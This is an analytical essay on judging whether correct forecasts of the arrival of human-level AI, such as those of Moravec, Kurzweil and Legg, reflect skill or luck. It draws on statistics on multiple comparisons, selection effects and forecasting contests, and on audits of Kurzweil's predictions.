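Other people's failures can also count against a person indirectly. Yekutieli describes an example by the statistician Stephen Senn in which a company tests several drug compounds and looks at the one with the largest measured effect. If the compounds are unrelated, the best estimate of that compound's true effect is a fifth of its measured effect, whether the company chose it in advance or because it came top. If the compounds belong to one chemical class with a shared effect, the estimate also depends on how the rest of the class performed, but having come top still makes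 no further difference.

The hardware-based forecasters are a class of this kind. Vinge and Yudkowsky also extrapolated from hardware and failed, so Moravec should get less credit to the extent that his supposed skill lay in that approach. Their failures do not reduce his credit for any skill of his own, such as realising that researchers would have to wait for cheap machines.

These sums treat the forecasts as independent, and they change a great deal if some of the forecasters copied each other. With the same three hits and nine misses, the ratio for the method could be any of the following:

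| How the twelve forecasts are related | Independent results | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3 hits, 9 misses | 0.3 |
| Four groups of three, each sharing one date | 1 hit, 3 misses | 0.7 |
| The nine misses all copy one forecast | 3 hits, 1 miss | 22 |
| The three hits all copy one forecast | 1 hit, 9 misses | 0.03 |

The last row is uncomfortable for admirers of the method, since the dates of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg are not independent.

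Even forecasters who have never heard of one another can make the same error, because they are all forecasting a single event. A war or an unexpected breakthrough would move the arrival date of human-level AI for all of them. The formula above ignores this and assumes that users of a sound method would make independent errors. Of the thirteen hardware-based analyses counted earlier, only Kurzweil's gives a date within three years of 2029. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the formula therefore gives odds of 175 to 1 against the method, which is too strong to be believable.

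Suppose instead that users of a sound method have a 90 per cent chance of a hit if events go as expected and a 10 per cent chance if there is a large surprise, and the two cases are equally likely. Each user still has a 50 per cent chance overall. But one hit in thirteen now counts against the method by only 1.5 to 1, because a single surprise could explain nearly all the misses. That is weaker evidence than one miss alone would be. A long list of forecasts of one event can therefore look far more informative than it is.

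### Corrections for multiple comparisons

Statisticians face the same problem whenever a researcher tests many hypotheses and highlights the best result. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, discuss a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected their grandchildren's risk of dying from heart disease. The researchers compared eight combinations of grandparent and grandchild. Only one, paternal grandmothers and their granddaughters, gave a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no real effect. The researchers put this one result in their paper's title.

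The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström objected that one such result in eight tests could easily be luck. He applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. He included 16 more tests from a secondary analysis, for a total of 24, which raises a p-value of 0.04 to 0.96.

If the same correction were applied to a pool of 100 forecasters with a chance rate of 15 per cent, nobody could ever pass. It correctly shows that a hit somewhere in the pool would be unsurprising if nobody had skill. But it doesn't give the probability that a particular successful forecaster is skilled, and using it for that purpose is another way of discounting twice.

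It is also unclear how many comparisons to count. *Bayesian versus frequentist statistical inference for investigating a one-off cancer cluster* considers a cluster of cases in Illawarra, an Australian district with a factory that produces benzene. The cluster looks real if one corrects for the roughly 50 other Australian cities with such a factory (p = 0.028), but looks like chance if one corrects for all 647 other local government areas (p = 0.304). A critic of AI forecasters could similarly count only the 65 forecasts in the edited MIRI dataset, or everyone who ever guessed a date, even in casual conversation.

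Sjölander and Vansteelandt think, on Bayesian grounds, that other tests matter when the hypotheses or the data are connected, and otherwise don't. They imagine someone who tests 20 unrelated ideas on separate data, including whether milk, red clothes or being born under a certain star sign causes cancer, and finds good evidence only for milk. The 19 failures are no reason to doubt the result for milk, because they contain no information about it. In the Swedish study the hypotheses were closely connected, so the seven null results did weaken the evidence for the eighth, and the researchers were right to print all of them. The same rule applies to the distinction between crediting a person and crediting a method, since users of one method share a hypothesis.

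Greenland and Hofman (2019) disagree with much of this in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*. They argue that non-Bayesian methods can use the same background information, and that the right correction depends on the purpose and on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. They also think informal judgement is hopeless in large searches. They are surely right that the harm matters. If a successful forecaster was probably just lucky, that is a much bigger problem for a government planning around the person's next forecast than for an editor looking for somebody interesting to interview.

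In practice the two schools can reach nearly the same answer. Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, showed that under common assumptions a Bayesian posterior probability equals a measure of the share of false positives among the results a researcher singles out. In the pool of 100, about 14 of the 17 hits are lucky, a false discovery rate of 85 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent is the probability of skill.

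The Bayesian approach depends on a good prior. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's view that "no further adjustment for selection is required", but shows that some priors cause problems. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that Dawid's view holds when selection acts on cases and their results together, as it does for Yekutieli's professor. It also stresses that the prior must be well calibrated.

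In a simulation, Yekutieli generated 100,000 effects, most of them tiny, and selected the 932 that stood out most. For each of these, he calculated a range meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. With the correct prior, 95 per cent of the ranges contained it, but only 65 per cent did with a flat prior, which treats every size of effect as equally plausible.

Readers make a similar mistake if they start by assuming that skill and luck are equally likely. After a hit, they raise the probability that the forecaster is skilled from 50 to 77 per cent, but the correct figure is 15 per cent if the forecaster came from the pool of 100.

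### Total evidence and the inverse gambler's fallacy

Philosophers know the difference between "someone" and "this one" mainly from a debate about whether there are many universes. The physical constants seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life. Some people take this as evidence for many universes, because at least one of many would be much more likely to have suitable constants than a single universe would.

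Hacking (1987), in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*, objected to reasoning of this kind. The ordinary gambler's fallacy is to think a double six is due after a long run without one. The inverse is to walk into a room, see someone roll a double six, and conclude that the dice must have been rolling for a long time. That roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six, however many rolls came before it.

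Roger White later based the objection on the *requirement of total evidence*, the principle that one should judge hypotheses by the most specific evidence one has. If there are many universes, it is more likely that some universe permits life. But we have the more specific evidence that this particular universe permits life, and the existence of other universes doesn't make that more likely if the universes have no influence on each other.

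White also described a case in which it is reasonable to infer a large number of rolls. Jane is asleep while an unknown number of players each roll a pair of dice once, and someone will wake her if any of them rolls a double six. When she wakes, she has good reason to think there were several players. In a second version, each sleeper has a partner, and Jane wakes only if her own partner rolls a double six. Waking up is then no evidence of how many others were playing.

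Most people who read about Moravec in 2026 are like Jane in the first version, because magazines would have profiled somebody if any well-known forecaster's date had looked right. If nobody is skilled, at least one hit is over five times as likely with ten people guessing as with one, so a hit gives these readers evidence that many people were guessing. Someone who bought *Mind Children* in 1988 and has followed only that forecast since is like Jane in the second version, and a hit would give them no evidence about how many others were guessing. But both readers should give Moravec the same credit if they agree on the prior and the chance rate.

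Epstein (2016), in *The Fine-Tuning Argument and the Requirement of Total Evidence*, argues that the requirement is wrong. Suppose you want to know whether most of the fish in a lake are large or small, and your net brings up a large one. That is evidence that most are large. But the fish is also a particular individual, which you name Asha, and you were equally likely to catch Asha in either kind of lake. So the more specific description seems to lose good evidence. Epstein's solution is to describe a result only in categories available before anyone saw it.

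The example isn't convincing, because "you caught Asha" leaves out Asha's size. The full evidence is that you caught Asha and that Asha is large. A fish you knew nothing about beforehand is more likely to be large if it comes from a lake of mostly large fish. Other philosophers also defended the requirement. In *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, Barrett and Sober (2020) find a flaw in Epstein's analysis of the example that interested them most. *In Defense of the Requirement of Total Evidence* (2022) holds that his counterexamples are not genuine on a natural reading of the requirement.

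The dispute about the universe is still open. *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* criticizes both sides for producing analogies without a theory of which ones are apt. We can judge forecasts without settling that dispute, because either Epstein's rule or the use of total evidence will stop an admirer from stretching the window. Epstein's rule forbids choosing a window after the event, and using total evidence replaces the window with the exact error.

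### Does it help to have said so in advance?

Moravec's admirers stress that he gave his date decades early. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from *accommodating* it, meaning that its author already knew the fact and built the theory to fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes agreed with Mill. He argued that people usually have some independent reason for a hypothesis they propose in advance, and that this reason deserves the credit, so a mere guess gains nothing from having come first.

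Patrick Maher's thought experiment is the best argument for prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand, and the first 99 prove correct. Almost everybody would trust the second person more about the last toss. Maher argues that people with a reliable method, however rare, are still far more common than people who guess 99 tosses by luck, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁹⁹. This is the same calculation as for the pool of 100, but with much stronger evidence. The tosses supply 99 bits, whereas an AI forecaster's single date supplies about 1.7, so Maher's conclusion does not apply to Moravec or Legg.

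White compares a theorist to an archer. When her theory fits a fact it wasn't built to fit, that is evidence that her way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. If she built the theory to fit the fact, that explains the fit, and we learn nothing about her aim. Nobody writing in 1988 could have built a forecast to fit what happened in the 2020s, so a correct forecast is some evidence of good aim. But Moravec gave several dates, and a reader who picks 2028 after seeing the outcome has done part of the fitting, which makes the match weaker evidence.

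Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger of accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is *overfitting*, where the theory fits the noise as well. In their example, Penny develops a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie uses all the data from the start. Penny's success is a reason to prefer her theory if we can't inspect the two theories, but it makes no further difference if we can compare their fit and simplicity directly.

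A hardware-based forecast is easy to overfit, because its author can adjust the estimate of the brain's computing power, the rate of progress and the delay between hardware and AI. Anyone writing today could choose values that give a date of 2029, and the result would not be evidence for the method. Moravec had to choose his values without knowing the outcome, which counts in his favour. He also published his reasoning, so readers can judge it directly instead of relying on the date alone.

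Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends the opposite preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data that a theory accommodated than data it predicted. The worry applies to AI forecasts because people have to judge whether human-level AI has arrived, and a forecaster has an obvious reason to say it has once the predicted date arrives. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor guards against this by leaving the decision to judges.

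## Can a striking hit be a sign of poor judgment?

A skilled forecaster, as defined so far, is more likely to have a hit than someone with no special insight. But a person with good judgment in general, whose forecasts have small errors on average, may be less likely than a reckless person to predict a particular event. If the evidence beforehand pointed against the event, sensible people will have followed it and missed, and many of those who predicted the event will be people who often make wild forecasts.

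The management researchers Denrell and Fang derived this result from a formal model in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in a survey of professional economists.

### Overreacting to weak signals

The model depends on extreme outcomes being rare. According to *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, a summary from NYU Stern, where Fang taught, managers who use all the available information seldom predict extreme outcomes. Managers who overreact to a promising sign predict them much more often, so they correctly predict more of the ones that happen.

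An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company's new products sell 100,000 copies on average, with a standard deviation of 20,000, and the company calls any product that sells more than 140,000 a blockbuster. About one product in 44 is a blockbuster. Before each launch, a market test gives the eventual sales plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 20,000. If the test gives 150,000, the best forecast is 125,000, halfway between the test result and the average, because half of the excess is probably error. A careful manager makes that forecast, while one who overreacts to the test forecasts 150,000 and announces a blockbuster.

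If sales and errors follow bell curves, the two managers have these long-run records:

| | Careful manager | Overreacting manager |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of products forecast to be blockbusters | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Share of those forecasts that are right | 61% | 18% |
| Share of actual blockbusters called in advance | 6% | 64% |

The overreacting manager is the worse forecaster but correctly predicts ten times as many blockbusters. A correct blockbuster forecast therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favour of overreaction. Even if only one manager in ten overreacts, those managers will make just over half of the correct blockbuster forecasts.

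The ratio of 10 combines two pieces of evidence. Forecasting a blockbuster at all favours overreaction by 34 to 1, while the forecast's coming true favours care by 3.3 to 1. A manager whose bold forecast comes true therefore looks better than one whose bold forecast fails, but being right doesn't count enough to outweigh the evidence of overreaction from making the forecast.

### The *Wall Street Journal* economists

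In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, Denrell (2013) explained that people who made wild but successful bets in the laboratory were the worst predictors on average, though others remembered them for their successes. Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, quotes him as saying that the wild predictions came from nonconformists with a high tolerance for risk.

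Denrell and Fang took their field data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasts. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011) quotes a *Boston Globe* article on the details. The survey covered roughly 50 economists, and the study used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005. Denrell and Fang called an outcome extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the economists' average forecast. They measured how often each economist made an extreme forecast when the outcome was extreme, and compared this with his or her average error on all forecasts.

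Economists who correctly predicted more extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed the actual outcomes by an average of 41.5 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. Connolly (2012), in *Famous economic oracles rarely pass the accuracy test*, quotes the paper's conclusion that this analyst "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

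Denrell's own example of a lucky call is a forecast by Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who couldn't keep up with demand for jeans at $250 a pair. Sohn's forecast was the most accurate in the last period of the data, but Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before it.

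A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that three years is a very short sample. This is a serious weakness. If the survey took place every six months, as the *Globe* article reports, there were only seven rounds, and all the economists faced the same few surprises. The critic also gives the correlation between calling extremes and average error as 0.53, so calling extremes accounts for only 28 per cent of the variation in average error. The analyst with six correct calls is a single case, and remembering only that analyst is itself a selection effect.

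The same critic thinks the measure guarantees the result, since people who often forecast extremes will have large errors. The critic is describing the mechanism in Denrell and Fang's model, but it operates only when extremes are rare. If most outcomes in those years had been extreme, the economists who forecast them correctly would have had the smallest errors.

It is less certain that bad judgment caused the errors. Denrell chose this survey partly because he thought its economists had no incentive to make optimistic forecasts. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same newspaper's panel because earlier research suggested that professionals may have reasons to make forecasts more extreme than accuracy requires. An economist who exaggerates for publicity may privately have excellent judgment, but anyone who relies on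 the published forecasts will do just as badly as if the economist's judgment were poor.

Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions do not signal competence at all, and that even two in a row are more likely to be a fluke. But he makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly forecast the result in all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, because he says Silver's forecast was much the same as many others', only more precise. The warning therefore applies to hits that were far from what well-informed people expected. It applies to Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg only if their forecasts were also far from those expectations.

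### Judging forecasters only after a catastrophe

People often wait for a catastrophe and then judge forecasters by whether they predicted it. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed that this method can make a terrible forecaster look better than a perfect one.

They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know in advance and a random part with twice the variance. The outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster knows the first part and predicts it. The second forecaster knows nothing and always predicts 0. The third, the "extremist", also knows the first part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average error on all the outcomes and on the highest 5 per cent.

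| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The highest outcomes average about 2.1, and most of that is luck nobody could have foreseen. For these outcomes, the perfect forecaster predicts about 0.7 on average and the extremist about 3.2, so the extremist is slightly closer. That is because the extremist always predicts something enormous, which works well when something enormous happens, and not because the extremist foresaw these outcomes any better.

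Sensible forecasters face a dilemma because the public pays attention to forecasts mainly after extreme events. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court sentenced six scientists to six years in prison for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

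Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by forecast instead of by outcome. This means checking what happened after every prediction of an extreme event, so that false alarms are counted too. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* uses this method to compare an AI system with a conventional one, selecting the cases in which both forecast a record, whether or not one followed.

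A reader who waits for human-level AI to arrive and then looks for people who named the right year is grouping forecasters by outcome. Grouping them by forecast instead puts Legg, who in 2009 expected human-level AI in 16 to 19 years, among the people who at various times thought it was roughly 15 to 25 years away. That group includes Good, for his 1970 forecast, and Yudkowsky, for his 1996 one, and both were wrong. Their failures show how often someone who relied on forecasts of this kind would have been disappointed, though they don't refute Legg, who was writing later and knew more.

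The dilemma is also a reason to look at what else a forecaster expected to happen soon. Someone who expects every technology to arrive early will look prophetic about any that does. Moravec's dates for general-purpose robots and fusion power were also too early.

### Why the best forecaster often loses

A contest where everyone answers the same long list of questions avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because the list includes events that didn't happen. But Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, found that even in such a contest the winner may not be among the best forecasters when the best are very good.

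Aldous simulated a contest with 300 contestants and 100 yes-or-no questions. The true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, with ten questions at each step. Each contestant had a fixed error, from 0 for the best to 0.3 for the worst, and on every question stated a probability that was randomly too high or too low by that amount. The penalty on each question was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the contestant with the lowest total won.

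In a contest between two people, a contestant with an error of 0.10 beats one with an error of 0.15 about 78 per cent of the time. But when all 300 competed, the most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the top few never won.

This is easiest to understand if every true probability is 0.5. The perfect forecaster answers 0.5 each time, takes a penalty of 0.25 on each question, and always finishes the 100 questions with 25. A contestant with an error of 0.1 answers 0.4 or 0.6, and the penalty is 0.16 for leaning the right way and 0.36 for leaning the wrong way. That averages 0.26 per question, or 26 in total. To beat 25, this contestant has to lean the right way on at least 56 questions, which happens about 14 per cent of the time. If twenty such people enter, at least one of them will beat the perfect forecaster 95 per cent of the time.

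The same arithmetic gives the results for other errors:

| Contestant's error | Average score | Chance of beating the perfect forecaster | Score after leaning the right way 65 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.00 | – | 25.00 |
| 0.05 | 25.25 | 31% | 23.75 |
| 0.10 | 26.00 | 14% | 23.00 |
| 0.15 | 27.25 | 7% | 22.75 |
| 0.20 | 29.00 | 2% | 23.00 |
| 0.30 | 34.00 | 0.1% | 25.00 |

Among 300 contestants, the luckiest will have errors that lean toward the actual outcome about 64 or 65 times. The last column shows that someone this lucky does best with an error of about 0.15. Smaller errors gain less from the luck, and larger ones hurt the score too much on questions where they lean the wrong way. The winner therefore tends to be someone of middling accuracy. The most accurate contestants can't have this kind of luck, because they all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score.

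MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculated how many questions it takes for skill to show. The forecaster with an error of 0.1 beats the one who knows the true probabilities about 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions, and 2 per cent of the time over 400. (The 16 per cent is a bell-curve approximation; the exact count above gives 14 per cent.) The error worsens the score by only 0.01 per question on average, but chance moves the score on a single question by ten times as much.

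MacKay won the York mathematics department's forecasting contest for the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. His margin over a colleague who had simply copied the bookmakers' odds averaged 0.002 per match. By his rule of thumb, a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if that margin is more than 0.02, so he concludes that he was probably lucky.

Judging forecasters on whether AI reached a milestone by a given date is like running a forecasting contest with one question. If the true probability is 0.5, a forecaster whose estimate is off by 0.1 has an even chance of outscoring one who gives the true probability, because the result depends only on whether the error was in the direction of the outcome. The same is true of a forecaster who is off by 0.3. A better score on one such question is therefore no evidence of a smaller error.

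Aldous's paradox itself probably doesn't apply to predictions of AI dates. It appears only when the best forecasters are reliably close to the true probabilities, and nobody predicting the date of human-level AI decades ahead can have been that accurate. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 0.15, the better forecasters won more often than the others, although still less often than one might guess. So winning a contest of 100 questions about AI would be respectable evidence of skill.

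He also warns that his contestants make independent errors, whereas real people who rely on the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction. In one variation, half the contestants always guessed too high and the other half too low. One of the most accurate contestants usually won when the outcomes were balanced, but some of the biased ones did better when the outcomes were lopsided. AI optimists and pessimists are divided in a similar way, but there is only one arrival date, so outcomes can't balance out, and an early arrival favours people who tend to predict early dates for any reason.

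### Was forty years a bold forecast?

Denrell and Fang called a forecast extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average. This rule is useless for calendar years, because 20 per cent of 2030 is about 400 years. It makes more sense for the number of years between the forecast and the predicted date, which has a median of 30 in the edited MIRI dataset.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Compared with 30 years | Actual wait if AI arrives in 2029 |
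|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988, for 2028 | 40 years | A third longer | 41 years |
| Kurzweil, 1999, for 2029 | 30 years | The same | 30 years |
| Legg, 2009, average of 2028 | 19 years | More than a third shorter | 20 years |

By this standard, Moravec correctly predicted an extremely late arrival, Legg correctly predicted an extremely early one, and Kurzweil made an ordinary forecast that came true, even though all three were forecasting the same event. Denrell and Fang's argument would give reason to doubt the judgment of only Moravec and Legg, in Moravec's case because he expected an unusually long wait.

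The comparison changes if the forecasters are set against academics. Most respondents to the 2006 poll thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away or would never come. Compared with them, all three forecasters look bold, and Legg, who wrote only three years later, looks very bold. Moravec's case is harder to judge because *Mind Children* appeared between two polls with different results. In Michie's 1972 survey, 59 per cent of the computer scientists expected human-level AI within fifty years, so a forecast of forty years would not have stood out.

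The crowd's average is only a substitute for the forecast the model requires, the one a careful person would have made from the available evidence. The average forecast of 50 professional economists is a fairly good substitute, because they study the same statistics and revise their forecasts regularly. The average academic opinion about human-level AI was probably a poor one. Many who answered "more than fifty years" or "never" may have thought about the question for only a few minutes, and a forecaster who disagreed with them after months of work was not necessarily overreacting. Todd found that experts have more recently underestimated progress.

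It is more useful to ask how much weight a forecaster put on weak evidence. Moravec's 1976 forecast looks like a plain overreaction, since he expected microprocessors to make prices fall much faster than before. His 1988 forecast was much more cautious. Legg had good reasons to expect human-level AI in the 2020s, but they hardly justified a 90 per cent probability for a period of only 18 years. A more careful forecaster might have chosen the same most likely year but given later years far more probability, a difference people can't see if they remember only Legg's "2025" or "2028".

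### Models of many events and a single arrival

Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe two views of forecasts about unique events, which they regard as ends of a spectrum. The first is that an event such as a politician's re-election has no true probability, or none that we can discover, so nobody can ever show that a guess of 60 per cent was better than a guess of 40 per cent. The second is that people who estimate probabilities more accurately will generally do better when they compete.

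They support the second view with a simple bet. Two people with different probabilities for an event bet at odds halfway between them, and stake more the further apart they are. If neither is biased, the more accurate person gains on average, by an amount proportional to the difference between their mean squared errors. But if the true probabilities are near one half and the two people have independent errors of typically 0.1 and 0.2, chance moves the result of one bet by about seven times the average gain. The less accurate person is therefore ahead nearly half the time after one bet, and it takes more than fifty bets for the more accurate person to have about a five in six chance of being ahead.

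The reasoning behind results about repeated forecasts also applies to AI dates. The likelihood ratio of 10 in the blockbuster example holds even for a manager who launches one product and retires, because it depends only on how often each kind of manager makes a correct blockbuster forecast. A long series of products lets us estimate those rates. Nobody can measure them for AI dates, so the numbers from the repeated forecasts can't be used there.

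The models also assume that forecasters play no part in what they predict, but Legg did. He co-founded DeepMind the year after he published his distribution, and he has spent much of his career trying to make something like his forecast come true. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model of a related problem, by Denrell and the management researcher Chengwei Liu, in which early success brings further success. The very top performers in the model tend to be those who benefited most from this feedback, while people just below them have more ability on average. This feedback matters much less for the date human-level AI arrives than for a career, since no single researcher can move that date by very much, but it matters more for a forecaster's fame.

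Whether a hit on an AI date suggests poor judgment depends mainly on how surprising the arrival was, given what people could have known. Suppose that 80 out of 100 forecasters are careful and the other 20 overreact to any promising trend, and that five of those 20 name a year close to the right one. If the evidence at the time pointed to a much later date, perhaps only four of the careful forecasters (5 per cent) will have named a year that early. The overreacting forecasters, a fifth of the pool, then account for five of the nine hits. If the evidence did point to about the right year, and half of the careful forecasters named it, the careful forecasters account for 40 of the 45 hits.

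Denrell illustrates the first case with music. Some people judged that Elvis Presley or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed, and he thinks they were probably being sensible, given the data they had. Anyone who had forecast that the Beatles would outsell everybody would have been right without good grounds. Moravec had better grounds, because the growth of computing power was a long, well-documented trend. But he could use the trend to date only the hardware, and he had to guess how long the intelligence would take to follow.

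## What can separate skill from luck when there is only one date?

One correct date is weak evidence of skill, but forecasters usually write down more than a date. They give reasons for expecting AI by then, they often describe what will happen before then, and many also make predictions about other things. Readers can check most of this without waiting for human-level AI.

### How several checks add up

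Suppose a forecaster makes two predictions, and a skilled forecaster would get each one right half the time and an unskilled one 15 per cent of the time. If both come true and the results are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply:

(0.5/0.15)² = 11

A single hit raises a 5 per cent prior that the forecaster is skilled to 15 per cent. A second hit raises it to 37 per cent, and a third would raise it to 66 per cent.

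Results are often not independent, so the second ratio has to account for the first result. Someone who predicts both the price of home computers and the speed of supercomputers is relying on one trend twice. Suppose once the first prediction has come true, the second comes true 90 per cent of the time for skilled forecasters and 75 per cent of the time for unskilled ones. The second hit has a ratio of only 1.2, and the two together have a ratio of 4 instead of 11.

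Carl Shulman gives an extreme case in a comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong's report on an audit of Kurzweil's predictions. A person could predict computer performance for each of a thousand consecutive minutes. The predictions would almost certainly all be right or all be wrong, so they would count for little more than one prediction.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that anyone whose model is good enough to date AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. He imagines Open Philanthropy replying that it gave only a wide range of dates, which takes no great skill at timing and so doesn't require detailed predictions about the next few years. That reply is fair for a forecast as wide as Cotra's, but Kurzweil can't give it, because he named a single year, and Legg hardly can, because he put 90 per cent of his probability into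 18 years.

### Kurzweil's record for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Armstrong and colleagues divided those for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. The volunteers took the statements in random order. Each rated at least ten and one rated all 172, for a total of 531 ratings. Since 2009 was obviously chosen as a round ten years ahead, a statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011.

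A second group of volunteers, from a website called Youtopia, rated the same predictions more harshly. Their ratings deserve less weight because nobody randomised the order. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, when 34 volunteers gave about 3,000 ratings of 105 statements. Kurzweil had meanwhile commissioned investigations of his own record for 2009, which gave him two scores very different from Armstrong's.

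| Assessment | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% | 10% |
| 2009, Kurzweil's first count | 94% (102 of 108) | – | – |
| 2009, Kurzweil's second count | 86% (127 of 147) | – | – |

Part of the gap may come from how each side counted. If one failed idea runs through four sentences, Kurzweil may count one failure and Armstrong four. But counting differences can hardly explain a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil makes poor use of feedback, and that readers should trust his model of exponential growth more than his personal judgment. This seems right, since a forecaster who counts misses as hits has no reason to change anything.

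It is harder to say whether 42 per cent is good, because the volunteers rated only accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues find the figure impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. The instructions for the later audit, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, told volunteers to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so a prediction that people will breathe oxygen would count as true. The statement with the best average rating for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Five predictions were rated plainly false by every volunteer who assessed them, and most of these were about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images.

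The audits therefore have no chance rate. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed getting one by asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results ten years later. Another reader had done roughly this as a teenager, marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book, and promised to look for the copy. Such a comparison would still be a little unfair to Kurzweil, because thinking of a prediction is often harder than judging it.

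How strongly a score favours skill depends heavily on the missing chance rate and the shared causes. Suppose an ordinary well-informed person would have got 30 per cent of the 172 statements right, and a skilled forecaster 42 per cent. A score of 42 per cent would favour skill by more than 200 to 1 if the statements were independent, but by only about 1.4 to 1 if they fell into ten groups that each succeeded or failed together. Many of Kurzweil's predictions depend on the same growth in computing, so the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

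His results also got worse with distance, from 42 per cent at ten years to 24 per cent at twenty. Some readers of the second audit suspected that he is usually right but early. In one version of this idea, his predictions come true ten years late, which would move his 2029 date for the Turing test to 2039. In another, everything takes twice as long as he expects, which would move it to 2059. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, his most famous forecast will not have been too early, as so many of the others were.

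Lateness is a serious fault by Kurzweil's own standards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says in his talks that he began to study the pace of technology because so many technology businesses build what they intended, but at the wrong time.

Kurzweil may be better at predicting AI than other subjects. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that several of his software predictions, such as machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true in the previous few years. His prediction of carbon nanotube computer chips was nowhere near coming true. The commenter thought that Kurzweil generally overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. This pattern counts in favor of the 2029 date, but it is odd given that his method is to extrapolate hardware trends.

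### Which part of Moravec's forecast was luck?

GPT-5.5 Pro's question, published by Gwern, of which part of Moravec's forecast was "accidentally right" has a different answer for each of his claims.

His claim that progress in AI depends on computing power has good support. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano describes a test of it, a set of experiments he commissioned to compare Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a much later program. With the later program's algorithms, a competitor in 1995 could have won while spending about one-fiftieth as much on computing as Fritz's owners did. Later hardware would have reduced the spending by far more than a factor of a thousand, so by this measure hardware had improved much more than software.

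If the goal is instead to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old algorithms can't reach that level on any realistic amount of hardware. So AI lacked both computing power, as Moravec said, and ideas, as McCarthy said, though the ideas that mattered were largely ways of using more computing power.

How much credit Moravec deserves for this depends on how many other people believed it. Gwern thinks hardly anybody did until the past few years, and points out that accepting the forecast in 1988 meant thinking that the leaders of AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind were all badly wrong. Moravec deserves a lot of credit compared with those leaders, but much less compared with other people who published dates, since many of them, including Waltz, also relied on the growth of computing power.

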